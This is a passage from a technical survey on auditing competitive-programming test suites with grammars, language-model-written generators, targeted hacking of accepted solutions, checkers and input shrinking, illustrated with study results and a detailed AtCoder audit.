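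The gap between 4 and 1,901 exaggerates the difference in bugs found. Many tests can expose the same bug, and some of DiffSpec's tests involved calls on which the implementations are expected to differ. Rao and colleagues examined a random sample of 200 tests and identified four distinct bugs, which the maintainers confirmed. Still, those bugs were in software that others had already fuzzed extensively.

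### When a grammar is worth writing

A grammar is rarely worth writing for a single contest problem with a flat format. The six rules for t test cases would take about six lines of Python, and Python can also shuffle a permutation or split a total into parts.

A grammar is more useful when the format is recursive, as with expressions or whole programs. It also makes sense for an audit of hundreds of problems, because a model can translate the statements into one compact notation and a person can review the results quickly. The same rules can parse existing inputs, so the auditor can check a grammar against the official tests to see whether it is too narrow. But the auditor still needs a separate validator, because a grammar that is missing a condition will accept the invalid inputs it generates.

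## Inputs and generators written by language models

Random generators and grammars produce inputs in the right format, but they contain no idea of how a program might go wrong. A language model has learned from many problem statements and from many correct and incorrect solutions, so it can suggest cases that programmers tend to forget. An auditor can use one in three ways:

- The model writes test inputs itself. For the haiku task, it might write 5 4 8.
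- The model writes a generator, and the generator produces the inputs.
- The model reads one candidate, looks for an error in it, and writes an input or a generator to expose that error.

If the model is not shown any candidate program, the inputs it writes form a blind suite, which the auditor can run against every submission to the problem. An input written for one candidate is an aimed input.

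### Writing inputs or writing a program

A model that writes an input directly has to produce every character of it, which is practical only for short inputs. As Wang and colleagues point out, no model can directly write out a graph with a million vertices. A generator has no such limit. These two lines of Python print 100,000 numbers, about a million characters in all:

```python
print(100000)
print(*range(10**9, 10**9 - 10**5, -1))
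```

The auditor pays for the model's work once, and every further input costs only a little computing time.

He et al. show that an inefficient program can pass when all the test inputs are short. In one AtCoder problem, a cafeteria sells up to 100,000 main dishes and up to 100,000 side dishes, and a program must find the most expensive pair that the cafeteria offers. AceCoder, an earlier method in which a model writes both the inputs and their expected outputs, produced 16 tests with at most five dishes of each kind. A program that tries every pair passed all 16 tests because it needs only 25 steps on the largest of them, but it would need 10 billion at the limits in the problem statement.

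When a model also writes the expected outputs, the inputs must be small enough for it to work out the answers reliably. He et al. tried a different method for problems without a reference solution. A model wrote a brute-force solution, ten generators for small edge cases and one input of maximum length. The brute-force program was too slow to provide an expected output for the long input, so a candidate passed that test if it finished in time. On 165 AtCoder problems, this suite accepted 17.7% of wrong programs, compared with 32.5% for AceCoder's.

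### CodeContests+: one program and about 20 commands

The generators in CodeContests+ take parameters, so one program can produce many kinds of input. Wang and colleagues had a language-model agent work through each problem as follows:

1. Read the statement and list the constraints.
2. Predict mistakes that contestants might make, and design inputs for them.
3. Write a generator that accepts parameters such as the size and type of the input.
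4. Write about 20 commands that run the generator with different parameters, from small inputs to large ones and including every special type.
5. Run the commands and check the results with the validator. If it rejects an input, send its error message back to the agent, which corrects the generator or the commands.

A small Python version for the haiku task could look like this:

```python
import random, sys

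kind = sys.argv[1]
r = random.Random(" ".join(sys.argv[1:]))
if kind == "random":
    t = [r.randint(1, 10) for _ in range(3)]
elif kind == "haiku":
    t = r.sample([5, 5, 7], 3)
elif kind == "sum17":
    t = r.choice([(a, b, 17 - a - b) for a in range(1, 11)
                  for b in range(1, 11) if 1 <= 17 - a - b <= 10])
print(*t)
```

Of the 75 triples that sum to 17, 72 expose the wrong program, so the command `sum17` finds the error 96% of the time, compared with 7.2% for `random`.

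The random seed comes from the text of the command, as in CodeContests+, so the same command always produces the same input. Adding a meaningless label, as in `sum17 b`, produces a new input. Counterexamples are easy to store because the generator and its one-line command are enough to recreate them.

To measure the suites, Wang and colleagues ran 1.72 million labeled submissions to 10,166 problems, which took more than 300 million program runs. They calculated a true-positive rate and a true-negative rate for each problem and counted the problems on which both were at least 90%. With an average of 25 tests per problem, CodeContests+ had over 80% more such problems than the original CodeContests, which had about 101 tests per problem. With 98 tests, it had almost twice as many as the original.

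A new seed gives another example of an idea the agent has already had, so running the same commands four or five times helped much less than writing them. If no command is designed to produce triples that sum to 17, extra seeds can find one only by chance, as in ordinary random testing.

Shi and colleagues later evaluated both sets of tests on 2,000 of the problems, after removing invalid inputs. On the 1,000 problems with a single correct output, CodeContests+ accepted an average of 96.0% of correct programs and rejected 85.7% of wrong ones. The original tests accepted 99.0% and rejected 76.3%.

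### HardTests: four kinds of input

He and colleagues give the model the problem statement, a reference solution and a validator. It then produces up to four kinds of input:

| Kind | How it works | Number of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The model imitates the sample inputs, with at most 300 characters each | 10 |
| Random | A generator draws from the ranges in the statement | 20 |
| By output | A separate generator for each type of answer, such as YES and NO | 10 per type |
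| Hacking | The model describes flawed solutions and writes a generator for each situation in which they would fail | 10 per situation |

A problem whose answers fall into a few types gets inputs chosen for each type, and other problems get random inputs. The haiku task needs inputs for each answer because only three of its 1,000 valid inputs have the answer YES. A set of 20 random inputs would include a YES case only about 6% of the time, so a program that always printed NO would usually pass.

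Splitting by output wouldn't reliably catch the sum-to-17 program, though, because most NO inputs have some other sum. The hacking inputs could catch it if the model identifies checking only the sum as a possible mistake and writes a generator for triples that sum to 17 but aren't a permutation of (5, 5, 7).

With GPT-4o, the whole procedure cost an average of $0.23 per problem.

### A slow program that random inputs miss

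One of the paper's examples, AtCoder's ABC139 C, involves a row of up to 100,000 squares with different heights. You choose a starting square and keep moving right as long as the next square is no higher than the current one. The program must print the largest possible number of moves.

A fast solution goes through the row once and counts the current run of moves, resetting the count whenever the height rises. A program written by Qwen2.5-Coder-14B instead starts again from every square. In Python, its main loop would be:

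```python
best = 0
for i in range(n):
    moves = 0
    for j in range(i + 1, n):
        if h[j] > h[j - 1]:
            break
        moves += 1
    best = max(best, moves)
```

This always gives the right answer, but it may take too long. The time depends on how far the inner loop gets before the height rises.

A 300-character input written directly by the model can hold at most about 150 squares. The program needs at most about 11,000 comparisons for those, which take negligible time.

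A large random input doesn't help either. Making at least k moves from a given square requires k + 1 heights in descending order, and for random heights this has a probability of 1/(k + 1)!. The average number of moves is therefore

1/2! + 1/3! + 1/4! + … = e − 2 ≈ 0.72.

The program makes about 1.72 comparisons per square, or 172,000 for the whole row, including the comparison that ends each run. It easily finishes in time.

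For the hacking inputs, the model wrote three generators with 100,000 squares each. One produced ascending heights, one alternated between 1 and a billion, and one produced the strictly descending sequence from the two-line program above. On ascending heights, the inner loop stops at once. On alternating heights, it makes at most one move. But on descending heights it runs to the end of the row from every square, which takes

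100,000 × 99,999 / 2 = 4,999,950,000 comparisons,

about 29,000 times as many as on random heights. The program exceeded its time limit and failed.

Two of the model's three ideas were useless here, but running a useless generator takes only a little computing time, and it may still expose a different error in another submission.

### Results for HardTests

He and colleagues compared suites using programs whose official verdicts they knew. The table shows the share of passing programs that were wrong and the share of correct programs that passed, each averaged over four difficulty levels.

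| Tests | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B: wrong among passing | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B: correct that pass | Human: wrong among passing | Human: correct that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 48.4% | 86.0% | 22.1% | 86.3% |
| TACO | 39.0% | 79.0% | 18.5% | 80.8% |
| HardTests, direct inputs only | 57.6% | 92.3% | 37.3% | 94.2% |
| HardTests without hacking inputs | 35.3% | 92.0% | 23.2% | 93.2% |
| HardTests, all inputs | 20.8% | 91.7% | 20.9% | 93.0% |

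Direct inputs alone did worst at catching wrong programs in both groups. Adding generators greatly improved detection and caused almost no additional correct programs to be rejected.

The hacking inputs helped much more with the small model's programs than with human ones. Most of this difference is probably due to slow programs. Of the wrong programs written by the three models in the study, 30.0% officially failed for being too slow, compared with 14.9% of the wrong human programs.

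On human submissions, TACO's tests accepted slightly fewer wrong programs than those of HardTests, but they rejected 19% of correct ones, against 7% for HardTests. HardTests is the better choice for an audit, because someone has to investigate every correct program that the tests reject.

### AutoCode, and why the comparisons disagree

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *AutoCode*, combine three kinds of generated input:

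- all combinations of small values;
- large random inputs and extreme ones, including values that cause overflow, lose decimal precision or defeat common shortcuts;
- inputs with a structure that makes slow algorithms take as long as possible.

The system removes invalid inputs and duplicates, then takes a sample that balances size, structure and difficulty. The main addition to the methods above is exhaustive small cases, which can catch mistakes that the model didn't write inputs to target, if those mistakes show up on small inputs.

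Zhou and colleagues compared AutoCode with four existing datasets on 7,538 problems, using 26 human submissions per problem, half of them correct. They used OpenAI's o3 as the model. The next table shows their results alongside those of Shi and colleagues for problems with one correct output.

| Suite | Zhou: correct programs accepted | Zhou: wrong programs rejected | Shi: correct programs accepted | Shi: wrong programs rejected |
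|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 53.7% | 92.3% | 99.0% | 76.3% |
| TACO | 73.1% | 88.5% | 96.5% | 83.7% |
| HardTests | 74.2% | 87.9% | 98.3% | 79.3% |
| CodeContests+ | 68.4% | 91.4% | 96.0% | 85.7% |
| AutoCode | 85.9% | 96.3% | Not tested | Not tested |

AutoCode did best on both measures in its own comparison. Its verdicts matched the official ones for 91.1% of submissions, compared with 81.0% for HardTests, the next best.

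The two studies report very different rates for the same datasets. Shi and colleagues removed invalid inputs first, which probably explains most of the gap for CodeContests, where about a third of the generated inputs are invalid. It can hardly explain the gap for CodeContests+, where only 0.3% are. How the programs were run may matter more. Shi and colleagues tested only C++ submissions and copied Codeforces' compiler settings, which can affect the verdict. Whatever the cause, rates from the two studies shouldn't be compared with each other.

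Zhou and colleagues also tested AutoCode on 720 recent Codeforces problems, this time using GPT-5 High and 33 model-written submissions per problem. It matched 98.7% of the official verdicts. In their abstract, they compare nearly 99% for AutoCode with less than 81% for HardTests, but these figures come from different sets of problems. The fair comparison is 91.1% for AutoCode with 81.0% for HardTests.

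On the recent problems, the full system accepted 1.3% of wrong programs. It accepted 1.7% without the exhaustive inputs, 1.6% without the random and extreme ones, and 1.4% without the inputs for slow programs. Each figure has a margin of 0.2 points, so the three reduced versions are hard to tell apart. When one kind of input is missing, the other two evidently catch most of the wrong programs it would have caught.

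All these studies treat the official verdict as the truth, which is a limitation for an audit. The rates they report measure how well a suite can replace the official tests, but not how much it adds to them. A suite that exposes a wrongly accepted program is counted as rejecting a correct one. If 4.4% of accepted programs are wrong, as in the AtCoder audit, a perfect suite would appear to reject 4.4% of correct programs.

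### Agents that test their own suite

In HardTests, the model describes flawed solutions but never runs them. A coding agent, which is a language model that can write files, run programs and read the results, can check its ideas as it builds a test suite. It can do this with only the problem statement and one reference solution, without seeing any candidate.

Such an agent can enumerate small cases and compare the reference with its own brute-force program on them. It can build extreme structures, such as a tree that is one long path, and measure how long the reference takes on them. It can also write deliberately wrong solutions and run the suite on them. If one passes, the suite has a gap, and the agent looks for an input that makes that solution fail.

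On the haiku task, an agent could use the sum-to-17 program as a probe, see that it passes the four original tests, and add 5 4 8 as a new test. If the probe also required a 7, the agent would add 7 4 6.

How well the method works depends on how closely the wrong solutions resemble real mistakes. If the tests reject every wrong solution, the suite may be strong, or the agent may have written only obvious errors. Small changes to a correct program can produce subtler errors. Zhou and colleagues use such changes to test interactors, the programs that exchange messages with a candidate solution in interactive problems. A model alters the reference slightly, for example by replacing < with ≤ or leaving out a check, and the system picks the interactor that accepts the original reference and rejects the most altered versions.

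### CodeHacker: reading the candidate first

People who write tests without seeing the candidate program have to guess what mistakes it might contain. An auditor who has the source code can also have a model read it and look for actual mistakes. Shi and colleagues built CodeHacker to do this, much as contestants on Codeforces hack one another's programs.

First, an analyst component studies the candidate with two tools. One runs the candidate on small inputs to check for a suspected bug. For example, if the candidate seems to assume that a graph is connected, the analyst tries a graph of two unconnected vertices. The other tool runs Python to calculate when an error will occur.

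For example, a candidate might store C(2N, N), the number of ways to choose N items from 2N, in a signed 64-bit integer, which can hold values up to about 9.2 × 10¹⁸. C(66, 33) is about 7.2 × 10¹⁸ and fits, but C(68, 34) is about 2.8 × 10¹⁹ and doesn't. The program is therefore right up to N = 33 and wrong at N = 34, and the analyst can calculate this boundary without searching.

CodeHacker then creates inputs in three ways. The first is a stress test at the limits of size and structure. In the second, the model writes a C++ generator from the analyst's plan and may revise it after a failure. The third is only for programs that use hashing. The expected output comes from running a reference solution, never from the model.

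### Breaking a hash

Hashing can cause errors that a blind suite almost never finds. Some programs compare long strings by converting each to a number, called a hash, and treating them as equal if their hashes match. This is fast, but different strings can have the same hash.

In a tiny version for two-letter strings, with a = 1, b = 2 and so on, the hash is the remainder when the first letter plus 31 times the second is divided by 101. The string "aa" gives 1 + 31 = 32, and "id" gives 9 + 31 × 4 = 133, which also leaves 32. The program would treat them as the same string.

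The candidate's source code contains the numbers 31 and 101, so an attacker who reads it can look for letter differences x and y such that x + 31y is a multiple of 101, such as x = 8 and y = 3. For longer strings and much larger numbers, Shi and colleagues use lattice reduction, a technique that finds small whole-number solutions to such equations.

If the hash has no such simple structure, CodeHacker generates many random strings and looks for any two with the same hash. With about 4 billion possible hash values, some 75,000 strings are enough for a 50% chance of a match, because they form about 2.8 billion pairs. This effect is known as the birthday paradox.

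A blind test gains much less from this effect, because it is written without knowing which hash to calculate. The hashes of two random strings would match about once in 4 billion attempts, so by the 3/p rule an auditor would need about 12 billion such pairs for a 95% chance of finding a match. A matching pair usually breaks only programs with the same numbers in their code.

Only about 0.4% of the submissions led CodeHacker to use this method, but it broke every one of them.

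### How often CodeHacker succeeds

Shi and colleagues tested CodeHacker on submissions that had passed the CodeContests+ tests but failed the official ones. In the paper, which appeared at a conference in July 2026, they report these success rates:

| Model | With extended reasoning | Without |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.8% | 23.8% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 51.4% | Not reported |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 38.4% | 20.1% |
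| Gemini 3.0 Flash Preview | 35.7% | Not reported |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.6% | 10.0% |

Extended reasoning, in which a model works through the problem at length before answering, made a large difference for all three models tested with and without it. That makes sense, because the model has to understand the algorithm, find the flaw and construct a valid input that triggers it. Stronger models have appeared since, so current models probably have higher rates.

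They may also be too high for an audit, since the official tests had already exposed all these programs, as in the LogiCase experiment.

With GPT-5-Mini, the success rate fell from 51.4% to 49.9% without the analyst, to 50.1% without the stress test, and to 46.6% without the chance to revise failed attempts. The separate analysis step therefore added little on average, and revision mattered more.

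Adding CodeHacker's successful inputs to CodeContests+ raised the share of wrong programs rejected from 85.7% to 96.3% on problems with one correct output. Part of this gain was guaranteed, because CodeHacker targeted wrong submissions from the same dataset. A fairer test would use submissions that CodeHacker had not used to generate inputs.

### Programs that had passed the official tests

UOJ-Bench comes closer to the conditions of an audit. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Problem Solving*, built it from submissions to the Universal Online Judge, a contest site where users can report an input that breaks an accepted program. The hacking task gives a model a wrong submission and asks for an input that exposes the error. *Beyond the Verdict* used two sets of these submissions:

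- 479 easy ones, which failed the site's standard tests;
- 1,046 hard ones, which passed those tests before a user found a counterexample.

The hard submissions are wrongly accepted programs. In the June 2026 results from Xu and colleagues, even the strongest models, given a single attempt, failed on more than half of a set of submissions that users had broken. The success rate rose above 90% with much more computing per submission.

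Repeated attempts can help explain the jump. If each attempt succeeded 40% of the time, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in five attempts would be 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that misunderstands a program once may well misunderstand it again. The actual success rate per attempt is therefore probably higher than 40%. Xu and colleagues consider the amount of computation too great for large-scale use.

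The best models also found errors in over 5% of submissions with full scores, across roughly 30 problems. This is stronger evidence for an auditor than any success rate on known errors, since nobody had selected these programs for being wrong.

Every program in the two hacking sets is wrong, so the sets can't show how a judge treats correct programs or how well it decides when to stop looking for an error and accept one. *Beyond the Verdict* (October 2026) therefore adds a second benchmark, USACO-Judge, made from USA Computing Olympiad problems. Its programs come from five human competitors and five models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Experienced programmers wrote a validator for every problem, and for the hard part of the benchmark they chose programs with different structures and a balanced range of scores.

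### Finding an input that separates two programs

*Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model two programs instead of one. The model can run both and use the results to revise its approach. It must then write a generator that produces valid input on which the two programs disagree. It doesn't have to determine which program is right.

A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model learned this task first from about 60,000 successful attempts by a larger model and then by trial and error. An attempt scored 1 if the input separated the programs, 0 if it was valid but didn't, and −1 if it was invalid.

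The main experiments used the generated inputs to choose among solutions, not to detect errors. A second model wrote 64 solutions to each problem, and the system ran them all on the inputs and chose the one that agreed most often with the others. The table gives the share of problems on which the chosen solution was correct, using 512 inputs per problem.

| Benchmark | Solution chosen at random | Random generators | Trained model |
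|---|---|---|---|
| USACO | 62.8% | 70.2% | 74.5% |
| LiveCodeBench | 66.2% | 70.4% | 73.7% |
| OJBench | 28.9% | 34.1% | 34.9% |
| ICPC-Eval | 16.6% | 22.2% | 25.8% |
| Codeforces | 33.2% | 40.1% | 46.4% |

Targeted inputs beat random ones on every benchmark, but only slightly on OJBench. Choosing by agreement can fail when the majority is wrong, so these figures understate how often the inputs separated correct programs from incorrect ones.

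In one case from Ma and colleagues, a benchmark's tests had accepted two solutions to the same task, which is to remove neighboring pairs from a list of numbers for the highest total score. Each removal scores the difference between the two numbers. On the list 98, 77, 2, 86, 25, 79, 96, one solution printed 159 and the other 167, so the tests had wrongly accepted at least one of them.

The list is short enough to check by hand. One number is always left over, and it must be in an odd position because the numbers on each side of it have to pair up among themselves. The best totals with the first, third, fifth or seventh number left over are 157, 99, 122 and 159, respectively. So 159 is correct, and the program that printed 167 is wrong. It ignored part of the rule that only neighbors can form a pair.

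In an audit, one of the two programs would be the candidate and the other the reference.

### Choosing between blind and aimed inputs

The main advantage of a blind suite is that the auditor can use it again. At the HardTests price of $0.23 per problem, a suite for 200 accepted programs costs about a tenth of a cent per program, plus the computing time to run it. Aimed search needs 200 separate sessions. If 4.4% of the programs are wrong, about 191 of those sessions are spent on correct programs and can't find anything. (A later section compares measured costs.)

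A blind suite also tests every candidate equally. With aimed search, two programs with the same error may get different verdicts if the model misses the error in the one that is harder to read.

Aimed search can find errors that depend on details of one program, such as the constants in a hash or the exact point at which a number overflows. These details cannot be inferred from the problem statement. Aimed search is therefore worth the effort when a single program is especially important, for example because it will serve as a reference for many others.

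The two methods also work well in sequence. An auditor can first run the blind suite on every candidate, which removes the programs with common errors with little effort, and then write inputs that target the most important survivors. The auditor then runs each new counterexample against all the other candidates too. The CodeHacker results give some indication of how much this reuse can help. Its inputs eliminated about three-quarters of the wrong programs that CodeContests+ had accepted, although the best single model had broken only 65% of its targets. Some of the difference may come from combining several models' inputs, but some probably comes from inputs that broke programs they weren't written for.

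## From a disagreement to a confirmed error

A disagreement shows only that two programs behaved differently on the same input. To find out whether the candidate is wrong, the auditor takes six steps:

1. Run both programs again several times, and drop the disagreement if it doesn't recur.
2. Run the validator on the input, and drop the disagreement if the input is invalid.
3. Compare the outputs by the rule in the problem statement, which may call for a tolerance or a checker instead of an exact match.
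4. Consult further references, such as other accepted solutions or a brute-force program.
5. Shrink the input until a person can check it by hand.
6. Record the evidence.

The first three steps are automatic and take little compute, so they come before any step that needs a person or a new program. The fifth sometimes has to come before the fourth, because brute force can't handle a large input until the auditor has shrunk it.

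### Failures that depend on the machine

In their AtCoder audit, Xie and colleagues reran each program flagged as incorrect three times on one Linux machine. They kept the flag only if the program gave the same wrong output every time or crashed every time.

One of their confirmed findings is a bug that could cause a failure on some runs but not others. AtCoder's abc167_e asks how many ways there are to paint a row of N blocks with M colors so that at most K neighboring pairs match. With N = 3, M = 2 and K = 2, every coloring qualifies, so the answer is 2³ = 8. The accepted program makes a table with N entries, numbered from 0, and on this input it writes to entry N, just past the end. It crashed on the team's machine, but C++ doesn't guarantee a crash. If that memory holds nothing important, the program may continue and print the correct answer.

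Three identical runs show that a failure is repeatable on one machine, but it might not occur on the judge's. For crashes, the team also had a model read the source code and name the cause. This is better evidence because the mistake in the code is the same on every machine.

Other crashes are the auditor's fault. A recursive program that walks down a tree that is a single path of 200,000 vertices accumulates 200,000 unfinished function calls. At 100 bytes per call, they take up 20 MB of the stack, the area of memory reserved for such calls. The program crashes on Linux, which commonly limits the stack to 8 MB, but finishes on Codeforces, which allows 256 MB. Shi and colleagues copied the Codeforces setting for their tests, and Xie and colleagues removed the limit to match AtCoder. Xie and colleagues also prevent their script for rerunning the submissions from starting on a Mac, because macOS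 caps the stack without warning and would make correct programs crash.

Time limits are harder to copy because running time depends on the processor. Suppose a problem allows 2 seconds and a correct program takes 1.8 seconds on the judge's server. On a machine half as fast, it takes 3.6 seconds and fails. Xie and colleagues added half a second to every limit, which would still be too little for this program, and excluded all time-outs from their findings.

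An auditor who wants to report slow programs can measure how the running time grows with input size. If the time quadruples whenever the input doubles, the algorithm is probably quadratic, whatever machine it runs on.

### Rounding and ties

Computers store most decimal fractions inexactly, so two correct programs can print slightly different numbers. In Python, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 gives 0.6. An exact comparison would report a disagreement between two programs that add the same numbers in a different order.

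Contest problems with decimal answers therefore usually allow a small absolute or relative error, ε. An output P(x) is acceptable if

|P(x) − f(x)| ≤ ε · max(1, |f(x)|),

where f(x) is the exact answer. The auditor has only the reference's output R(x), which may itself be off by the same amount. Take ε = 10⁻⁶ and an exact answer of 0.5. If the reference prints 0.4999992 and the candidate prints 0.5000007, both are acceptable, although they differ by 1.5 × 10⁻⁶. When the difference is between one and two tolerances, the auditor needs a more precise reference to decide.

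A tolerance can also hide real errors. With ε = 10⁻⁶, a program that prints 2,000,001 instead of 2,000,000 passes, because the allowed error is 2. If the task is to count something, that program is wrong. The auditor should use a tolerance only where the problem statement specifies one.

Ties cause similar false alarms. Suppose the task is to print the number of the contestant with the highest score, and the scores are 7, 9 and 9. One program keeps the first 9 it finds and prints 2, while another keeps the last and prints 3. If the statement specifies the smallest number, 3 is an error. If it allows any winner, both outputs are correct. If it doesn't mention ties, the reference's choice is arbitrary, and the auditor should drop the disagreement unless the official tests show which output the problem-setter wanted.

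Xie and colleagues treated findings labelled precision or tie-breaking as the riskiest, because more than one output can be correct. They checked all 56 and overturned none.

### Several correct outputs

Some problems have far too many correct outputs to list. Wang and colleagues point out that n tasks can have up to n! valid orderings. Fifteen tasks with no dependencies have about 1.3 trillion. The auditor needs a checker for such problems.

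For example, Shi and colleagues broke a submission to Codeforces problem 1388A. In this problem, a number is "nearly prime" if it is the product of two different primes, such as 6, 10, 14 or 15. Given N, a program must write it as the sum of four different positive integers, at least three of them nearly prime, or print NO if that is impossible. (The original problem puts several values of N in one input.) The smallest possible sum is 6 + 10 + 14 + 1 = 31.

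The candidate prints NO for N below 31. Otherwise it prints YES and then 6, 10, 14 and N − 30. This works except at N = 36, 40 and 44, where N − 30 repeats one of the first three numbers. For N = 36, it prints 6 10 14 6.

Suppose the reference prefers 6, 10 and 15. For N = 50 it prints 6 10 15 19, and the candidate prints 6 10 14 20. Both are correct. An exact comparison would report a disagreement for nearly every N above 30, and only three of those would be real errors. This checker finds them:

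```python
def nearly_prime(x):
    factors = []
    d = 2
    while x > 1:
        if x % d == 0:
            factors.append(d)
            x //= d
        else:
            d += 1
    return len(factors) == 2 and factors[0] != factors[1]

def acceptable(n, lines):
    if n < 31:
        return lines == ["NO"]
    if len(lines) != 2 or lines[0] != "YES":
        return False
    a = [int(t) for t in lines[1].split()]
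    return (len(a) == 4 and len(set(a)) == 4 and min(a) > 0
            and sum(a) == n
            and sum(nearly_prime(x) for x in a) >= 3)
```

(A practical version would also reject text that isn't a number, where this one stops with an error.)

The checker doesn't use a reference, because every condition is easy to test directly. Often a checker can't test every condition that way. If the task is to print a shortest route, the checker can confirm that the route exists and add up its length, but it needs the reference's length to know whether a shorter one exists. Some outputs are hard to check even with a reference. Shi and colleagues mention problems where the checker has to decide whether two graphs have the same structure, or compute where shapes intersect with high precision.

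### When the checker is wrong

Small errors in a checker can produce wrong verdicts. Without the condition `len(set(a)) == 4`, the checker above would accept 6 10 14 6 and miss the candidate's only mistake. With `== 3` in place of `>= 3`, it would reject the candidate's correct output for N = 45, 6 10 14 15, because all four numbers are nearly prime.

To find such slips, CodeHacker attacks and repairs its checkers in the same kind of loop as its validators. A language model proposes a small input with two outputs:

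- In a deception attack, the output is wrong but resembles a correct one. If the checker accepts it, the checker is too lax.
- In a rejection attack, the output is correct but unusual, for instance because it differs from the standard solution's. If the checker rejects it, the checker is too strict.

On the nearly-prime problem, the output 6 10 14 6 for N = 36 would be a good deception attack, and the output 6 10 14 15 for N = 45 would be a good rejection attack.

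As with validators, a mislabeled example could make a correct checker worse. Shi and colleagues therefore have a second model review each example, use only inputs small enough to solve easily, and require a step-by-step derivation of the correct output.

One checker they replaced was for Codeforces problem 25B, where a program must split a string of digits into groups of two or three, separated by hyphens, so 1234 becomes 12-34. The original checker, from CodeContests+, deletes all spaces before checking the output, so it accepts "1 2-34". It also accepts "12-34-", because the C++ function that splits the line ignores an empty piece after the last hyphen. The new checker reads the output character by character and rejects both.

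The new checker may be too strict. It rejects all spaces, including trailing spaces, which many judges ignore. A correct program that prints a trailing space would fail.

On 1,000 problems that need a special checker, repairing the checkers raised the share of correct programs accepted from 95.50% to 96.62%, and the share of wrong programs rejected from 82.08% to 84.04%. The old checkers had evidently rejected some correct programs and accepted some wrong ones.

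### Shrinking the input and recording the result

A failing input with thousands of values is hard to check, and most of the values usually have nothing to do with the error. The auditor can remove them automatically by deleting part of the input, correcting any counts, and running the validator and both programs again. If the candidate still fails, the auditor keeps the shorter input. If not, the auditor restores the deleted part and tries deleting another.

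One example from the AtCoder findings is the problem abc141_e, which asks for the length of the longest substring that appears twice without overlapping. The accepted program compares every position with every later one but does not update its answer while handling the first position. If the string's first letter is the only one that repeats, the program prints 0 instead of 1.

Suppose a fuzzer finds this error with the string qwerq. Shrinking could go as follows:

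| Input | Change | Expected | Candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 / qwerq | Original input | 1 | 0 |
| 3 / qrq | Delete "we" | 1 | 0 |
| 2 / qq | Delete "r" | 1 | 0 |
| 2 / aa | Replace each q with a | 1 | 0 |

Deleting another letter would leave no repeat, so both programs would print 0 and the failure would disappear. The last row is the input that Xie and colleagues published for this program, and a reader can confirm in seconds that the correct answer is 1.

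If a program has two errors, deleting values from the input may leave a shorter input that no longer triggers the error the auditor was studying but still triggers the other. The shorter input is still a counterexample if it is valid and the expected output is correct, but the auditor should keep the original input too.

Each finding needs a record detailed enough for someone else to repeat the check. Xie and colleagues store the submission's identity and official verdict, the failing input and the validator's decision on it, the reference solutions that supplied the expected output, and the agent whose tests exposed the error. They also released software that recalculates every reported number from the stored results. The sites' terms don't allow them to republish the submissions, so anyone who wants to rerun a program has to fetch it by its public number. Recording the compiler and its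 settings would also be sensible, since they can affect whether a program crashes.

### The AtCoder audit from start to finish

The full audit by Xie and colleagues shows how many disagreements are eliminated at each stage. It is a preprint from August 2026, so its numbers have not been peer reviewed.

The team started with 126 problems of medium difficulty from AtCoder's beginner contests. They kept the 106 that had enough reference solutions and only one correct output per input. For each problem, they went through the accepted C++ submissions in CodeNet, a public collection of contest submissions, and took the first 200 that compiled, or all of them if there were fewer. That gave 20,375 programs, about 8.9% of the accepted C++ submissions to those problems.

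Five coding agents each wrote up to 50 inputs per problem. They worked from the problem statement and one reference solution, and never saw the submissions or the official tests. A majority vote of eight reference solutions, including that one, later set the expected outputs, so it could not decide them alone. The main findings came from OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4, whose inputs made 746 accepted programs crash or print a wrong output when the official tests, rerun on the same machine, did not.

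| Stage | Removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Programs initially flagged | | 746 |
| Timed out on the official tests | 10 | 736 |
| Failure not reproducible | 7 | 729 |
| Expected output corrected by more accepted solutions | 125 | 604 |
| Difference due to rounding | 15 | 589 |

The 10 time-outs were real, but the team couldn't count them as errors that the official tests had missed, because those tests stopped the programs when the team reran them.

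The fourth row matters most because all 125 failures were perfectly repeatable. These are the accusations described earlier that a larger vote overturned, and 123 of them came from a single problem. If the team had stopped after rerunning the programs, 140 of their 729 findings (19%) would have lacked support.

Of the 589 programs that remained, 545 printed a wrong output and 44 crashed. They came from 74 of the 106 problems.

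The team then applied the same process to the other four agents' findings. The individual totals ranged from 514 to 597, and many programs appeared on several agents' lists. Together the five agents confirmed 906 wrong programs, including 317 that Codex had not.

### Checking the confirmed findings again

Xie and colleagues tested these results in two further ways. In one, mentioned earlier, they rechecked the 589 Codex findings with newly written solvers. They needed only 188 different inputs for the 545 programs with wrong outputs, because one input often exposed errors in several programs. They report no disagreements between the new solvers and the expected outputs.

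That zero is slightly generous, because it leaves out the problem on which brute force overruled the new solver.

They then ran the same kind of check on the other agents' findings, and it confirmed 905 of the 906. The new solver produced no usable output for the remaining one.

In the other test, one of the researchers reviewed 203 findings and reversed none. The sample included the one unconfirmed finding. The team drew the other 202 at random within each problem, with a cap so that no problem could dominate. From those 202, the team calculated a 95% confidence interval for the share of findings that are false, and its upper end is 1.87%.

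The calculation is short. When a sample of n findings contains no false ones, the upper end of the interval they used (the Wilson interval) is

z² / (n + z²), with z = 1.96.

For n = 202 this gives 3.84 / 205.84 = 1.87%, or about 17 of the 906 programs.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, but they are not, because one wrong expected output can lead to dozens of false accusations, as happened with the 123 that were withdrawn. Sampling each problem separately helps, because a problem whose findings were all false would probably show up in the sample. A larger weakness is that the reviewer was one of the authors, and a person who expects a finding to be correct may not look hard for a reason to reject it. An outside reviewer could repeat the review from the published records, which would be more useful than a tighter bound.

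### When the reference is a developer's fix

Contest problems are much easier to audit than repairs to real software because the problem statement defines the correct output for every valid input.

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. In each task, a coding agent receives an issue, such as a bug report, and writes a patch (a set of code changes) to resolve it. The benchmark accepts the patch if it passes the test files that the project's developers changed when they fixed the same issue. The developers' own fix is the natural reference solution.

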